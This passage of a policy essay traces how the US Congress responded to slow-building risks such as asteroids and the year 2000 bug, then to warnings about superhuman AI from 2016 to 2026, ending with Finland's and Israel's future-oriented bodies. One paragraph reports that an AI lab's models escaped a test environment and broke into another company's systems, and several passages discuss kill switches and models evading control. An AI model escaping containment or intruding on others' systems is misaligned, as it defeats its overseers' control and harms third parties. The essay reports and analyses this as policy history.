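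Astronomers could find objects of this size fairly cheaply with ground-based telescopes. They were close to the goal by 2009, according to the National Academies' *Defending Planet Earth* (2010), and had found 95 percent by 2014.

In 2005 Congress set a much harder goal in an act named after Brown, who had died in 1999. Congress declared that asteroids and comets near the Earth "pose a serious and credible threat to humankind", in the words of the US Code's *George E. Brown, Jr. Near-Earth Object Survey*, and told NASA to aim to find 90 percent of those at least 140 metres wide by the end of 2020. Rohrabacher, the House sponsor, spoke against Brad Sherman's AI study that same year, so he was evidently willing to take a remote danger seriously at least when dealing with it did not restrict anyone's business.

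Five years after the act, Congress still had not provided money for the survey. Physics Today's *NASA will not meet goal of finding 90% of near-Earth asteroids* (2014) reports that NASA had found only 10 percent of the objects by 2014, even though its funding for the work had risen tenfold in five years. The agency's inspector general blamed too few staff and poor organisation. Golovich (2023) reports in *On the Need for a Near-Earth Object Characterization Constellation in Low-Earth Orbit* that the share was about 35 percent at the 2020 deadline, and estimates that finishing would take another 40 years at that rate.

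Nearly 20 years after the act, Brian Babin, the Texas Republican who chaired the House Science Committee, told a hearing covered by the space journalist Leonard David that the share was 44 percent. *Scientists have found 40,000 asteroids that could hit Earth* (Todd, 2026) reports that astronomers catalogued their 40,000th near-Earth asteroid in 2026. That figure includes many smaller rocks that do not count towards the goal.

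Many of the missing asteroids are too dark to see easily from the ground, so NASA is building a space telescope, the NEO Surveyor, to detect the heat they give off. SpacePolicyOnline's *Asteroid-Hunting Telescope Clears NASA Review, But Two-Year Delay Hikes Cost* reports that the launch slipped from 2026 to 2028 and the expected cost rose from at most $600 million to $1.2 billion. NASA's inspector general attributed the delay to limited funding, according to The Washington Times (2026). NASA later hoped to launch in 2027, and in October 2026 it was still assembling the spacecraft (NASA, 2026).

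The low chance of a serious impact makes the 15-year delay less reckless. NASA has already found nearly all the asteroids large enough to threaten civilisation, and one 140 metres wide hits the Earth only about once in 20,000 years. The chance of such an impact during the delay is therefore less than one in 1,000. An impact that size would still devastate a region, though, and the telescope costs little compared with that damage.

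### The year 2000 bug: a deadline nobody could move

Programmers had long stored years as two digits to save memory, so many computers could not distinguish 2000 from 1900. Specialists had described the problem in print since the 1970s. Congress held its first hearing on it on 16 April 1996, according to Nunno's *Year 2000 Problem* (1999). Witnesses estimated that repairs would cost the federal government $30 billion and the world up to $600 billion.

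Daniel Patrick Moynihan, a New York Democrat, commissioned a study from the Congressional Research Service that year. In July he wrote to President Clinton proposing a special commission, but Clinton did not create one, according to *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem*, by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem. Moynihan, whose party was in the minority, tried again with a bill in January 1997, but it also failed.

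Robert Bennett, a Utah Republican, did better because he became chairman of a Senate subcommittee on financial services. He and the chairman of the full committee asked six financial regulators what they were doing about the year 2000 bug. Some could show little more than a general awareness of it, so Bennett held a hearing in July 1997. Stephen Horn, a California Republican who chaired a House subcommittee, published grades for federal agencies' progress, which were easy for reporters to repeat and embarrassing for agencies that failed.

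Congress passed its first measures on the year 2000 bug in September 1996, five months after the first hearing. It told the Pentagon to assess the risk and buy products that could handle the year 2000, and ordered the White House budget office to estimate the cost of repairs and set a timetable.

Three larger laws took effect within five days in October 1998. A defence law moved $1 billion to the Pentagon's year 2000 repairs. A second law gave companies some protection from lawsuits if they shared information about their own repairs, and Congress passed it less than 12 weeks after members introduced it. The third, a spending law, provided emergency money for the Pentagon and other agencies. The House had removed such money from two earlier bills because some members wanted matching cuts elsewhere.

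Americans spent about $100 billion on the year 2000 bug, of which the federal government spent $8.5 billion. On 1 January 2000, some Medicare payments were delayed, some credit cards were charged twice and a spy satellite system had faults, but there were no major failures. Many people concluded that experts had exaggerated the danger.

The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem judged in *Y2K Aftermath* (2000) that the spending had been necessary. The committee was partly judging its own work, and it admitted that it found the small number of problems abroad "somewhat surprising". It thought it had underestimated how many repairs other countries made in the last two months of 1999. Some countries had also simply set their computers' clocks back, which postponed the problem.

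Slate's *Was Y2K a Waste* points out that Britain, Canada, Denmark and the Netherlands spent about as much per person as the United States, so the contrast with other countries was smaller than critics suggested. Leon Kappelman, an information systems professor who had worked on the preparations, estimated to Slate that 80 to 90 percent of the money was well spent. Nearly ten years after the date change, no government agency had gone back to check.

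The clearest overestimate of the year 2000 problem concerned chips built into other equipment. In late 1998 and early 1999, experts expected 2 to 3 percent of them to fail, but tests in the last months of 1999 pointed to a failure rate of 0.001 percent, at least 2,000 times lower. If Congress had ordered tests on a large random sample of chips in 1996, it might have saved a lot of money and worry. There is better evidence that ordinary business software needed repair, because utility companies told the Senate that their repairs had prevented widespread failures.

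### Which differences go with speed?

Four well-known cases can show that some simple explanations are wrong, but they cannot prove a general rule, especially when there are more possible explanations than cases. Six explanations, each present or absent, can combine in 64 ways. The explanations also overlap, and Congress was much more divided by party in 2009 than in 1977.

The fixed date helped with the year 2000 bug because nobody could argue that the deadline might be later, but it only made Congress hurry at the end. The date had been just as certain in 1976, and Congress held no hearing until less than four years were left. The ozone warning had no fixed date, yet it led to a law in three years. A deadline set by Congress doesn't always work either. The asteroid act called its 90 percent target a "goal", and NASA faced no penalty for missing it.

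The total cost of acting is also a poor guide to how quickly legislatures act. The asteroid telescope costs about a seventh of what the federal government spent on the year 2000 bug, yet it has taken far longer. Who pays and who benefits matters more. A bank that repaired its computers was protecting its own business, but no company loses customers because NASA is slow to find asteroids. A power company that cuts its emissions pays the cost itself, while the benefit is spread across the world.

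A visible example of harm seems to lead to hearings and research money more reliably than to rules. Hansen's testimony is the best evidence, because he had given senators similar warnings in the two previous years and got a much bigger response during a heatwave. Even then, Congress paid for research and did not limit emissions. The comet that hit Jupiter led to a search that Congress was slow to fund properly. But Congress acted on the year 2000 bug even though it had caused very little visible harm by 1996.

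Committed chairs helped in much the same way. Brown, Horn and Bennett could all put a subject on the calendar, while Moynihan, who saw the year 2000 problem early, could not. Al Gore, then a Democratic congressman from Tennessee, also led hearings on climate change in the early 1980s. The hearings helped save research money from the Reagan administration's cuts, but Congress still passed no limits on emissions.

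Organised opposition best explains why Congress mostly stopped at research and subsidies on climate. CFC manufacturers fought regulation too, but companies that made spray cans could replace CFCs, and Johnson Wax did so before any federal rule required it. Nobody lobbied against fixing the year 2000 bug or finding asteroids, yet NASA still missed its asteroid deadline, so a lack of opposition is not enough to get work done on time if delays hurt nobody influential.

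Congress was not consistently faster when it had an expert office, either. OTA was open throughout the period from 1976 to 1995, when Congress moved slowly on climate. Congress held its first hearing on the year 2000 bug less than seven months after OTA closed, and then relied on the Congressional Research Service and the General Accounting Office. The bug was much easier to understand than superhuman AI, but it shows that Congress could still react quickly to a technical warning without OTA.

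The availability of substitutes is the explanation with the strongest evidence, because the ozone and climate cases each allow a direct comparison. CFCs do the same damage whether they come from a spray can or a refrigerator. The government banned most CFC sprays in 1978, when replacements were easy to find, but didn't restrict CFCs in refrigerators for another decade. Hydrofluorocarbons and carbon dioxide both warm the planet, but Congress ordered a large cut only in hydrofluorocarbons, which manufacturers already knew how to replace.

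But companies' work on substitutes can also depend on whether they expect regulation. DuPont cut back its research on CFC replacements in the early 1980s, when further limits looked unlikely, and resumed it in 1986, when a treaty seemed to be coming.

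## What turned warnings about AI into bills and laws in the United States?

Nobody has a safe substitute for frontier AI, whereas spray-can makers could replace CFCs cheaply. The companies that build frontier AI can also afford a lot of lobbying. Given the record on climate change, one would expect Congress to respond to warnings about AI with hearings, studies and research money rather than rules, and that is roughly what it did from 2016 to 2026. Three states passed binding rules in that time, and by December 2026 members of Congress were proposing much stronger ones.

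### Before ChatGPT

On 30 November 2016 Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, chaired the Senate's first hearing devoted to AI. One witness was Greg Brockman of OpenAI, a year-old laboratory that was openly trying to build general AI, a system that can match people across many kinds of tasks. But the hearing mostly covered the technology's benefits, research funding and economic competition.

Senators had official encouragement to focus on the near term. In October the Obama White House had published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, which agreed with most industry experts that general AI was at least decades away. It concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligent machines "should have little impact on current policy". The report also asked companies to tell the government if they expected to reach important milestones soon. Such reporting was an easy way to prepare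 for a slow risk, but Congress did not require it by law.

In December 2017 Maria Cantwell, a Democratic senator from Washington, and colleagues from both parties introduced the FUTURE of AI Act, which would have created a committee with 19 voting members to advise the Commerce Secretary. The bill defined general AI but called it a "notional future" system. Weaver (2018), in *Everything Is Not Terminator*, took this to mean that general AI would not arrive any time soon and called the definition unnecessary. He lists ten subjects for the committee's advice, including bias, privacy and rural opportunities, but not the loss of control of advanced AI. Congress never passed the bill, though it copied much of the bill's definition of AI into a defence law in August 2018.

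Two subcommittees of the House Science Committee held a hearing on 26 June 2018. Barbara Comstock, the Virginia Republican who opened it, said general AI was "decades away", according to the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence* (2018). She quoted Elon Musk's warning about the risk to civilisation and asked whether people might one day lose control of their machines, then said her constituents were more concerned about cybersecurity, privacy and jobs. Neither she nor Daniel Lipinski, the senior Democrat on her subcommittee, mentioned in their opening statements that Brad Sherman had raised the same danger before the same committee 15 years earlier.

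Lamar Smith, the committee's chairman, was more worried about falling behind. He said that by some accounts China was investing $7 billion in AI through 2030, while the Pentagon's unclassified spending in 2016 was only $600 million. The comparison was weak, because $7 billion spread over 12 years is about $600 million a year. Still, competition with China probably did more than any warning to produce the National AI Initiative Act of 2020. Congress passed it as part of a defence bill, over President Trump's veto, on 1 January 2021. The act coordinated and expanded federal research and told the government's standards institute to write voluntary guidance on managing AI's risks. Unlike the nanotechnology law of 2003, it had no provision on AI that exceeds human ability.

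### Senators meet Sam Altman

On 16 May 2023, less than six months after ChatGPT's release, a Senate Judiciary subcommittee asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, how to regulate his industry. He said a new agency should license the most capable models and test whether they could copy themselves and escape. Richard Blumenthal, the chairman, read out Altman's 2015 statement that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and added, "You may have had in mind the effect on jobs." Altman answered the question about jobs, although his statement had referred to extinction.

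In July Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, warned the same subcommittee more directly that superhuman AI might be only a few years or a couple of decades away. Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, its senior Republican, published a plan for licensing in September. Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, ran nine private forums with executives, researchers and campaigners, one of them partly about "doomsday scenarios". In a report published in May 2024, he and three colleagues called for at least $32 billion a year for AI research outside defence, but left most questions about regulation to the committees.

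Public attention explains this burst of hearings better than a change in what experts knew. Experts had known about GPT-3 since 2020, but Congress had barely reacted to it. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, for example, entered the House in 2001 and was a member when it debated Sherman's clause. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026), he writes that he has spent "the last four years" learning about AI and its dangers, or since about the time of ChatGPT's release.

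Attention alone did not produce a law on frontier AI, and the industry stopped asking for one. In May 2025 Altman told a Senate committee chaired by Cruz that requiring government approval before releasing powerful models would be disastrous for America's lead. That month Trump signed a law against sexual deepfakes, which had identifiable victims and few defenders.

### Why the states went first

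In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down and take reasonable care to prevent disasters. The state's attorney general could have sued those who didn't.

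OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed California's AI safety bill, SB 1047. So did Zoe Lofgren, who had sat on the House Science Committee in 2003 and was now its senior Democrat. She thought the bill focused too much on hypothetical dangers. Anthropic judged that the benefits of an amended version probably outweighed its drawbacks. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, partly because it applied only to the most expensive models, whether or not anyone used them in risky settings.

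Newsom then asked for advice from a group of experts whose leaders included Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist who had testified at the 2018 House hearing. The group recommended making companies disclose more and letting outsiders check their claims. Wiener used these ideas in SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly a year after his veto. The law requires large developers to publish a safety plan and follow it, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. It does not require them to be able to shut a model down. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) expects how California carries out the law to affect AI rules elsewhere in the country and abroad.

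New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it close to California's law. Illinois lawmakers passed a third law, SB 315, in the spring of 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three as dealing with transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

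California acted even though it has more AI companies than any other state, which suggests that legislatures were not mainly protecting local industry. Two differences from Congress probably mattered more. Democrats controlled both chambers and the governor's office in all three states, and their bills did not face a filibuster. Wiener could also return with a narrower bill within months of losing. The narrower bill required little more of companies than several of them had already promised, which made it easier to pass but a weaker response to the original warning.

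### The fight over state laws

Companies facing several state laws often prefer a single federal one, especially if it overrides the state laws and adds few requirements. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have blocked most state regulation of AI for ten years. Cruz promoted a version in the Senate. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, and Cantwell led the opposition, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it on 1 July. Supporters of preemption also failed to get it into that year's defence bill. In December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal them.

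On 4 June 2026, Republican Jay Obernolte and Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan published a 269-page draft, the Great American AI Act, that offered preemption in exchange for federal safety requirements. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the draft would, for three years, have overridden state laws on developing AI models but not laws on using them. Large developers would have had to publish safety frameworks, including plans for models that circumvent oversight, with penalties of up to $1 million a day for violations.

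Brad Carson, a former congressman who runs the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), called preemption a "generational mistake". ARI had started running advertisements in Massachusetts that week urging Trahan to oppose it. In July she and Obernolte introduced the safety part of the draft as the FRONTIER Act, with narrower preemption. States would no longer be able to add new duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits or incident reports, but would keep their powers over subjects such as privacy and child safety. Trahan's office credits the change to criticism from Public Knowledge, a consumer group that now backs the bill. ARI was less satisfied because the new version had no expiry date.

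The state laws therefore helped create a federal bill by giving companies a reason to want one and by supplying much of its text. The FRONTIER Act defines catastrophic risk in nearly the same way as California's law, including the figures of 50 people killed or seriously injured or $1 billion in damage, and the phrase about a model "evading" its developer's control. The sponsors say in the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) that the preemption clause is aimed at laws like those of California, New York and Illinois.

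Other federal proposals combined AI safety with older disputes. Blackburn's draft also covered internet companies' liability and the governance of online platforms, according to Manatt's *Major Federal AI Developments Signal a Rapidly Shifting Regulatory Landscape*. The Great American AI Act would have renewed a cybersecurity law that was already stuck in Congress for unrelated reasons. The FRONTIER Act left these issues out, so members had fewer reasons to vote against it.

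### What the FRONTIER Act would do

The bill would apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations and place more duties on bigger companies. Any developer of such a model would have to publish a report on its abilities and risks before or when releasing it. Developers with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would also need a safety framework and a yearly audit. For the largest companies, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period, a licensed outside organisation would judge whether the precautions were good enough. If that organisation found an imminent danger of catastrophe, it would have to tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours.

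The secretary could then restrict the model for 45 days on preliminary evidence, or for a renewable period of 90 days after a full written finding. The company could demand a hearing at which the government would have to justify the order.

This would let officials react quickly to an unexpected danger. However, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would allow them to raise, but not lower, the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending. If researchers found a way to train an equally dangerous model with a tenth of the computing power, Congress would have to pass another law to cover it. The bill also counts precautions as adequate when a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. ARI objected that companies would weigh these themselves before releasing a model, despite having strong incentives to release it.

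### An incident and two other bills

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into another company's systems. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, mentioned the incident when she and the other sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The incident cannot have been the reason for the bill, because most of the bill's main ideas were already in the June draft, but it affected what members asked for next. Kelley reported that by late August Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic sponsor, wanted to add rules on containing models.

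The incident had a more direct influence on the AI Kill Switch Act, which the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the same day. Their bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow them down, suspend them or shut them off, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to do so. California's vetoed bill had contained a similar shutdown requirement, which many people at the time considered a precaution against science fiction. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) presents the federal bill as an answer to the OpenAI incident and cites a poll in which 86 percent of voters supported the idea of a kill switch. By October, Brett Guthrie, the Republican chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, also supported a kill switch for models that "go rogue" (Hashim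 and Irwin, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*, 2026).

A warning from inside the industry led to another bill. In July more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including some chief executives, asked the government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. George Whitesides, a California Democrat, and Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, responded with the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act. The bill would require the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal office that tests AI models, to track how well AI systems can develop their successors.

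The Office of Rep. George Whitesides' *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI* says that evaluators could ask companies how much AI research their systems complete without human review. This is an inexpensive way to look for the "positive feedback loop" that Sherman described in his 2007 speech, but it would depend on companies cooperating and would not limit what they build.

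Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat in the House, also proposed a bill on superintelligence.

Voters were pressing members of Congress too. PYMNTS's *Democrats Roll Out Wave of AI Bills as Voter Concerns Mount* (2026) linked the Democrats' proposals that June to concern about AI's effects on people's communities. This pressure came before the OpenAI incident, so Congress already had drafts to work on when the incident occurred, and an election was less than four months away.

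### What the White House did while Congress debated

Presidents could act without waiting for a committee, but their successors could undo what they did. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025. His administration initially prioritized faster development, and in March 2026 it sent Congress a legislative framework that included a proposal to preempt state laws.

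The Trump administration became more interventionist as models improved. In early June 2026 Trump set up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models. Soon afterwards the Commerce Department used an export law to shut down two Anthropic models with advanced hacking abilities, which Lieu's office called an "awkward" use of the law. In October the White House unveiled a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) says that by December this group had given frontier developers until the end of the month to hire external safety auditors. It says the administration was by then, in effect, requiring companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model.

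Companies already faced some federal control without a frontier AI law. That may have reduced the pressure on Congress to pass one, but it also gave companies a reason to want a law, since it would tell them what to expect. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have made its emergency orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. That would have protected companies from improvised orders, though it might also have slowed the government's response to an unforeseen danger.

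### Lobbying for and against

Both sides raised large sums for elections. Leading the Future, a political group that opposes strict state regulation of AI, said it had raised $125 million in 2025. Its backers included Greg Brockman, the OpenAI co-founder who had testified to Congress in 2016 and 2018, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. These figures cover only part of the spending, and they measure money raised for elections rather than money spent on lobbying.

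Opponents of state regulation had more money in these two groups, but it had not won them a preemption law by December 2026. Large companies also had other ways to influence legislation. In October, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make dangerous models harder to stop. The company said it would revise the draft after safety advocates objected (Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). By then, companies were arguing more about who could block a release, and on what grounds, than about whether Congress should regulate them.

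Senate negotiators wanted a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and preempt state laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). John Thune, the Republican majority leader, was reportedly preparing a bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar, but by early October they seemed far from a deal. Some Democrats feared that Republicans would rush a bill through after the November election.

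### The bills of December 2026

Republicans lost both chambers in that election, and the leading proposals changed within a month. On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act and promised the full text later, Targeted News Service reported. The new version would let states keep stronger laws and added self-improving AI systems as a category of catastrophic risk. The same day two Democrats, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, and the Utah Republican Celeste Maloy outlined the SAFE AI Act. Jacobs called it "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states, according to her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December.

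| | Revised FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead sponsors | Trahan, a Democrat | Schiff, a Democrat | Two Democrats and a Republican |
| Who checks the models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Releasing a new model | No binding federal safety standards, but the government can block a dangerous model | The developer needs government approval first | The model must meet federal safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block it |

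Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three. It would let CAISI limit how fast a company's models gain new capabilities, or how much the company puts into developing them, and require meaningful human oversight. In practice, CAISI could ban AI research that no human supervises. The bill would also make developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to third parties.

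The main problem with the SAFE AI Act is that most of its measures would take effect 18 months after it passed, although its emergency powers would apply almost immediately. If Congress passed it in January 2027, the delayed measures would start in July 2028. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) quotes the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who in November put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three. Others expect it much later, but if it does arrive within that year, most of the law would start too late.

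Dropping preemption also removed a provision that companies and many Republicans wanted in a deal. Obernolte had not joined the revised FRONTIER Act by early December, though Trahan said they were still talking. Even with Democratic majorities, a bill would normally need some Republican votes to reach 60 in the Senate, and Trump could veto it.

California may therefore act first again. In November, a report commissioned by Newsom recommended that the state be able to cap AI self-improvement and order emergency shutdowns. The governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, promised to work with the legislature on the report's recommendations starting in January.

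### How far Congress has got, and what remains of the early warnings

Congress funds AI research and federal work on testing and standards, but on AI beyond human ability it has only mandated a study. A defence law that Trump signed in December 2025 told the Pentagon to set up a committee on AI more advanced than any existing system, including artificial general intelligence, and report on its findings. The federal rules that would bind frontier developers are still proposals, and the strongest of them came after the eleven committee-approved bills that Saxena counted in September.

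The 2026 texts take little directly from the early warnings. The July FRONTIER Act takes its definition of AI from the 2020 law, not from the 2003 clause on machines that exceed "human capacity", and its wording on loss of control comes from California. Some of the people are the same, though. In 2018, Beyer sat on the subcommittee that heard general AI described as decades away, and Sherman was still drafting his own amendments in June 2026.

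People outside Congress mostly kept the warning alive. The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the danger in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Altman recommended the book in the 2015 essay that Blumenthal later read aloud. The Center for AI Safety, a research group concerned with the same danger, helped sponsor SB 1047. The people who brought these ideas back to Washington included executives whose companies were building the technology, and many of them now expected superhuman AI within a few years. Congress began writing strong bills only after the warning was no longer about the distant future.

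## Do committees and commissioners for the future change what parliaments do?

Several legislatures have created rules, committees or commissioners to draw attention to dangers before they become urgent. Most can only give advice, though some can also demand answers and a few have been able to delay decisions.

### Three American attempts

In 1974 the House of Representatives added a "foresight provision" to its rules, according to the Wilson Center, a Washington think tank. It requires committees to "undertake futures research and forecasting" on the subjects they cover, but provides no money or staff and sets no penalty for committees that ignore it. The rule already applied to the House Science Committee in 2005, when members rejected Brad Sherman's AI study. *Foresight*, an article in First Branch Forecast, a newsletter about Congress, quotes the rule while making the case for foresight,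 which suggests that committees do little of it.

Members of Congress also formed the Congressional Clearinghouse on the Future in 1976, a small bipartisan group in which Al Gore and Newt Gingrich were both active. It could share information but had no power over committees. In September 1980 it asked House committees to name the big issues they expected in the 1980s. Collecting the answers took more than two years, according to *Congressional Clearinghouse for the Future*, an entry in the user-edited database LittleSis. The House stopped funding groups of this kind in January 1995, when Gingrich became Speaker.

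Congress went further in 2022 with the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act. Senators Rob Portman, an Ohio Republican, and Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, introduced the bill that June. As introduced, the U.S. Senate's *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022) would have set up a committee of officials from several agencies. In the final law, Congress gave the committee's job to the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA).

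The U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security* sets out their duties. They had to report within a year and must report again every ten years. Each report must include experts' estimates of the risk to human civilisation over the next 30 years, with separate estimates of how likely a catastrophe is and how much damage it could do. It must also list possible threats, even very unlikely ones. The act names pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids, comets, supervolcanoes and sudden climate change, and refers to "emerging technologies" without naming AI. The reports go to four committees that deal with homeland security, the armed forces or infrastructure, but not to the House Science Committee, which had heard Sherman's warning.

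The Department of Homeland Security asked a centre run by RAND, a research organisation, to assess global catastrophic risks. In the resulting report, *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) gave AI its own chapter and warned that it could disempower people, destabilise society and make nuclear war and pandemics more likely. They called the chance of an AI catastrophe "deeply uncertain" and did not put a number on it because there was little evidence or rigorous modelling to draw on. They expected the risk to grow over the next decade but could not say how much.

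This was more honest than the dates without reasons that the House Science Committee collected in 2003. But members still had no way to compare AI with other dangers, and Willis and colleagues did not say what evidence should prompt members to act. The study did list some precautions, such as keeping the ability to roll back a system that goes wrong and pausing development until safety protocols exist. However, Willis and colleagues wrote that planning for response and recovery was "not applicable" to AI, given the uncertainty about how a catastrophe might happen. That seems too pessimistic, since officials could prepare for a long loss of power or communications without knowing what would cause it.

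RAND's *Assessing Global Catastrophic Risk* (2024) announced the study on 31 October 2024, ten months after the first report to Congress was due. The next report is not due until December 2033, which is too long to wait for news about AI. FEMA may also struggle to produce it. GAO found that the agency dropped its strategic plan in 2025 and then cut staff without analysing what workforce it needed. The study also had little influence on the FRONTIER Act, which drew on California's law instead.

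### Finland's Committee for the Future

Finland has the oldest parliamentary committee for the future, a type of committee that deals with long-term questions and usually does not draft laws. Two members with university backgrounds, Eero Paloheimo and Martti Tiuri, led the campaign for it. Paloheimo collected the signatures of 167 of the 200 members of parliament for a motion to require every government to report on long-term challenges. The collapse of the Soviet Union had just pushed Finland into a severe recession, so members had seen how quickly the country's circumstances could change.

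Parliament set up the committee in 1993 to answer the first report. Some members thought existing committees could do the same work, and the Constitutional Law Committee voted 13 to 4 against making the new one permanent. The full parliament overruled it by 96 votes to 73. The committee has 17 members, four clerks and about €70,000 a year for research.

Once in each four-year term, the government must send parliament a report on a long-term subject, such as an ageing population or the future of work. The committee questions dozens of experts, mostly academics, and drafts parliament's reply, which can include resolutions on what the government should do. The government then reports every year on how it has responded. Unlike unfinished bills in Congress, the resolutions carry over after an election and stay in force until the committee drops them.

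This process can keep a distant problem on the agenda, but its effect is limited because many resolutions are so broad that no single ministry is responsible for them. The committee also usually finishes its reply near the end of the term, when members have little time to debate it.

*Encouraging a longer time horizon* (Koskimaa and Raunio, 2020) draws on the committee's documents and 14 interviews, mostly with its members, its chairs and senior parliamentary officials. It reports that the committee produced 76 publications from 2000 to 2018, many of them more than 100 pages long, which few members had time to read. The committee also sent other committees 82 formal statements, or about four a year, compared with an average of almost 20 for all committees. Only one of the 82 concerned legislation. The committee deliberately avoids bills because arguing over them would split its members along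 party lines.

Several interviewees believed that the committee's reports on welfare reform, digital education and population had influenced later government programmes. Four of the six prime ministers appointed between 2000 and the study had sat on the committee. One of them, Jyrki Katainen, said the experience had "significantly affected my political priorities". This evidence is suggestive but weak, because many of the interviewees had worked on the committee or led it, and politicians already interested in the future may have been more likely to join it.

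Hanretty and Koskimaa (2025), in *A More Future-Oriented Legislature?*, ran a better test by comparing how often the same members talked about the future in the full chamber before, during and after their time on the committee. Serving on it added roughly one sentence about the future in every 300. If a typical speech had 15 sentences, that would mean one extra sentence in every 20 speeches. The effect is probably real but small, and the test covered only what members said, not how they voted.

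In *Resources are scant, but with the right tools we can tackle short-termism*, Tynkkynen, an insider, credits the committee with teaching a generation of politicians to think about the future, but admits that some members consider it second tier and that most Finns do not know what it does.

The committee took an early interest in AI. In April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT came out, it invited two characters created with the language model GPT-3 to a meeting, according to Koskimaa and Raunio's *Curtailing political short-termism in legislatures*. The meeting was about the United Nations' development goals, so the members were trying out the technology rather than discussing how to control it. The binding rules for frontier AI came from the EU, as in Germany and Denmark, so the committee's effect on lawmaking is hard to judge.

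A temporary committee has even less chance to follow up its work. In December 2021 a House of Lords committee created for a single inquiry published *Preparing for Extreme Risks*. The report criticised the British government's risk assessment for looking only two years ahead, and called for an Office for Preparedness and Resilience under a chief risk officer. The government replied in 2022 that it was already preparing a resilience strategy, and it never created the office. It later appointed a head of resilience, promised Parliament an annual statement on risks, and extended its assessment to five years for accidents and natural hazards. Five years is still too short for a danger that is decades away, but the committee no longer existed and could not press for a longer period.

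### Israel and Hungary: the power to delay

A commissioner for future generations is an official whose job is to speak for people too young to vote or not yet born. Israel's parliament, the Knesset, created such a post in March 2001 on the initiative of Yosef Lapid, leader of the Shinui party. Shlomo Shoham, a judge who had been a legal adviser to a Knesset committee, served a single five-year term, with professional staff and his own line in the Knesset's budget.

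The Knesset's *Commission for Future Generations* describes how Knesset staff sent Shoham every bill and he decided which ones mattered for future generations. Committee chairs had to invite him to their debates on those bills, and members received a summary of his opinion before they voted. He could also demand documents from ministries, local councils and state-run companies, though a minister could withhold them on security grounds.

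Shoham could delay bills because the law required committee chairs to give him "reasonable time" to prepare an opinion. It did not specify a number of days, and the English translation leaves it unclear whether he or the chair would decide what was reasonable. Shoham rarely used this power, and only behind the scenes. FDSD's *Knesset Commission for Future Generations* (2017), published by a foundation that studied democracy and sustainability, quotes him as saying that delaying a bill risked "drawing antagonism from all sides".

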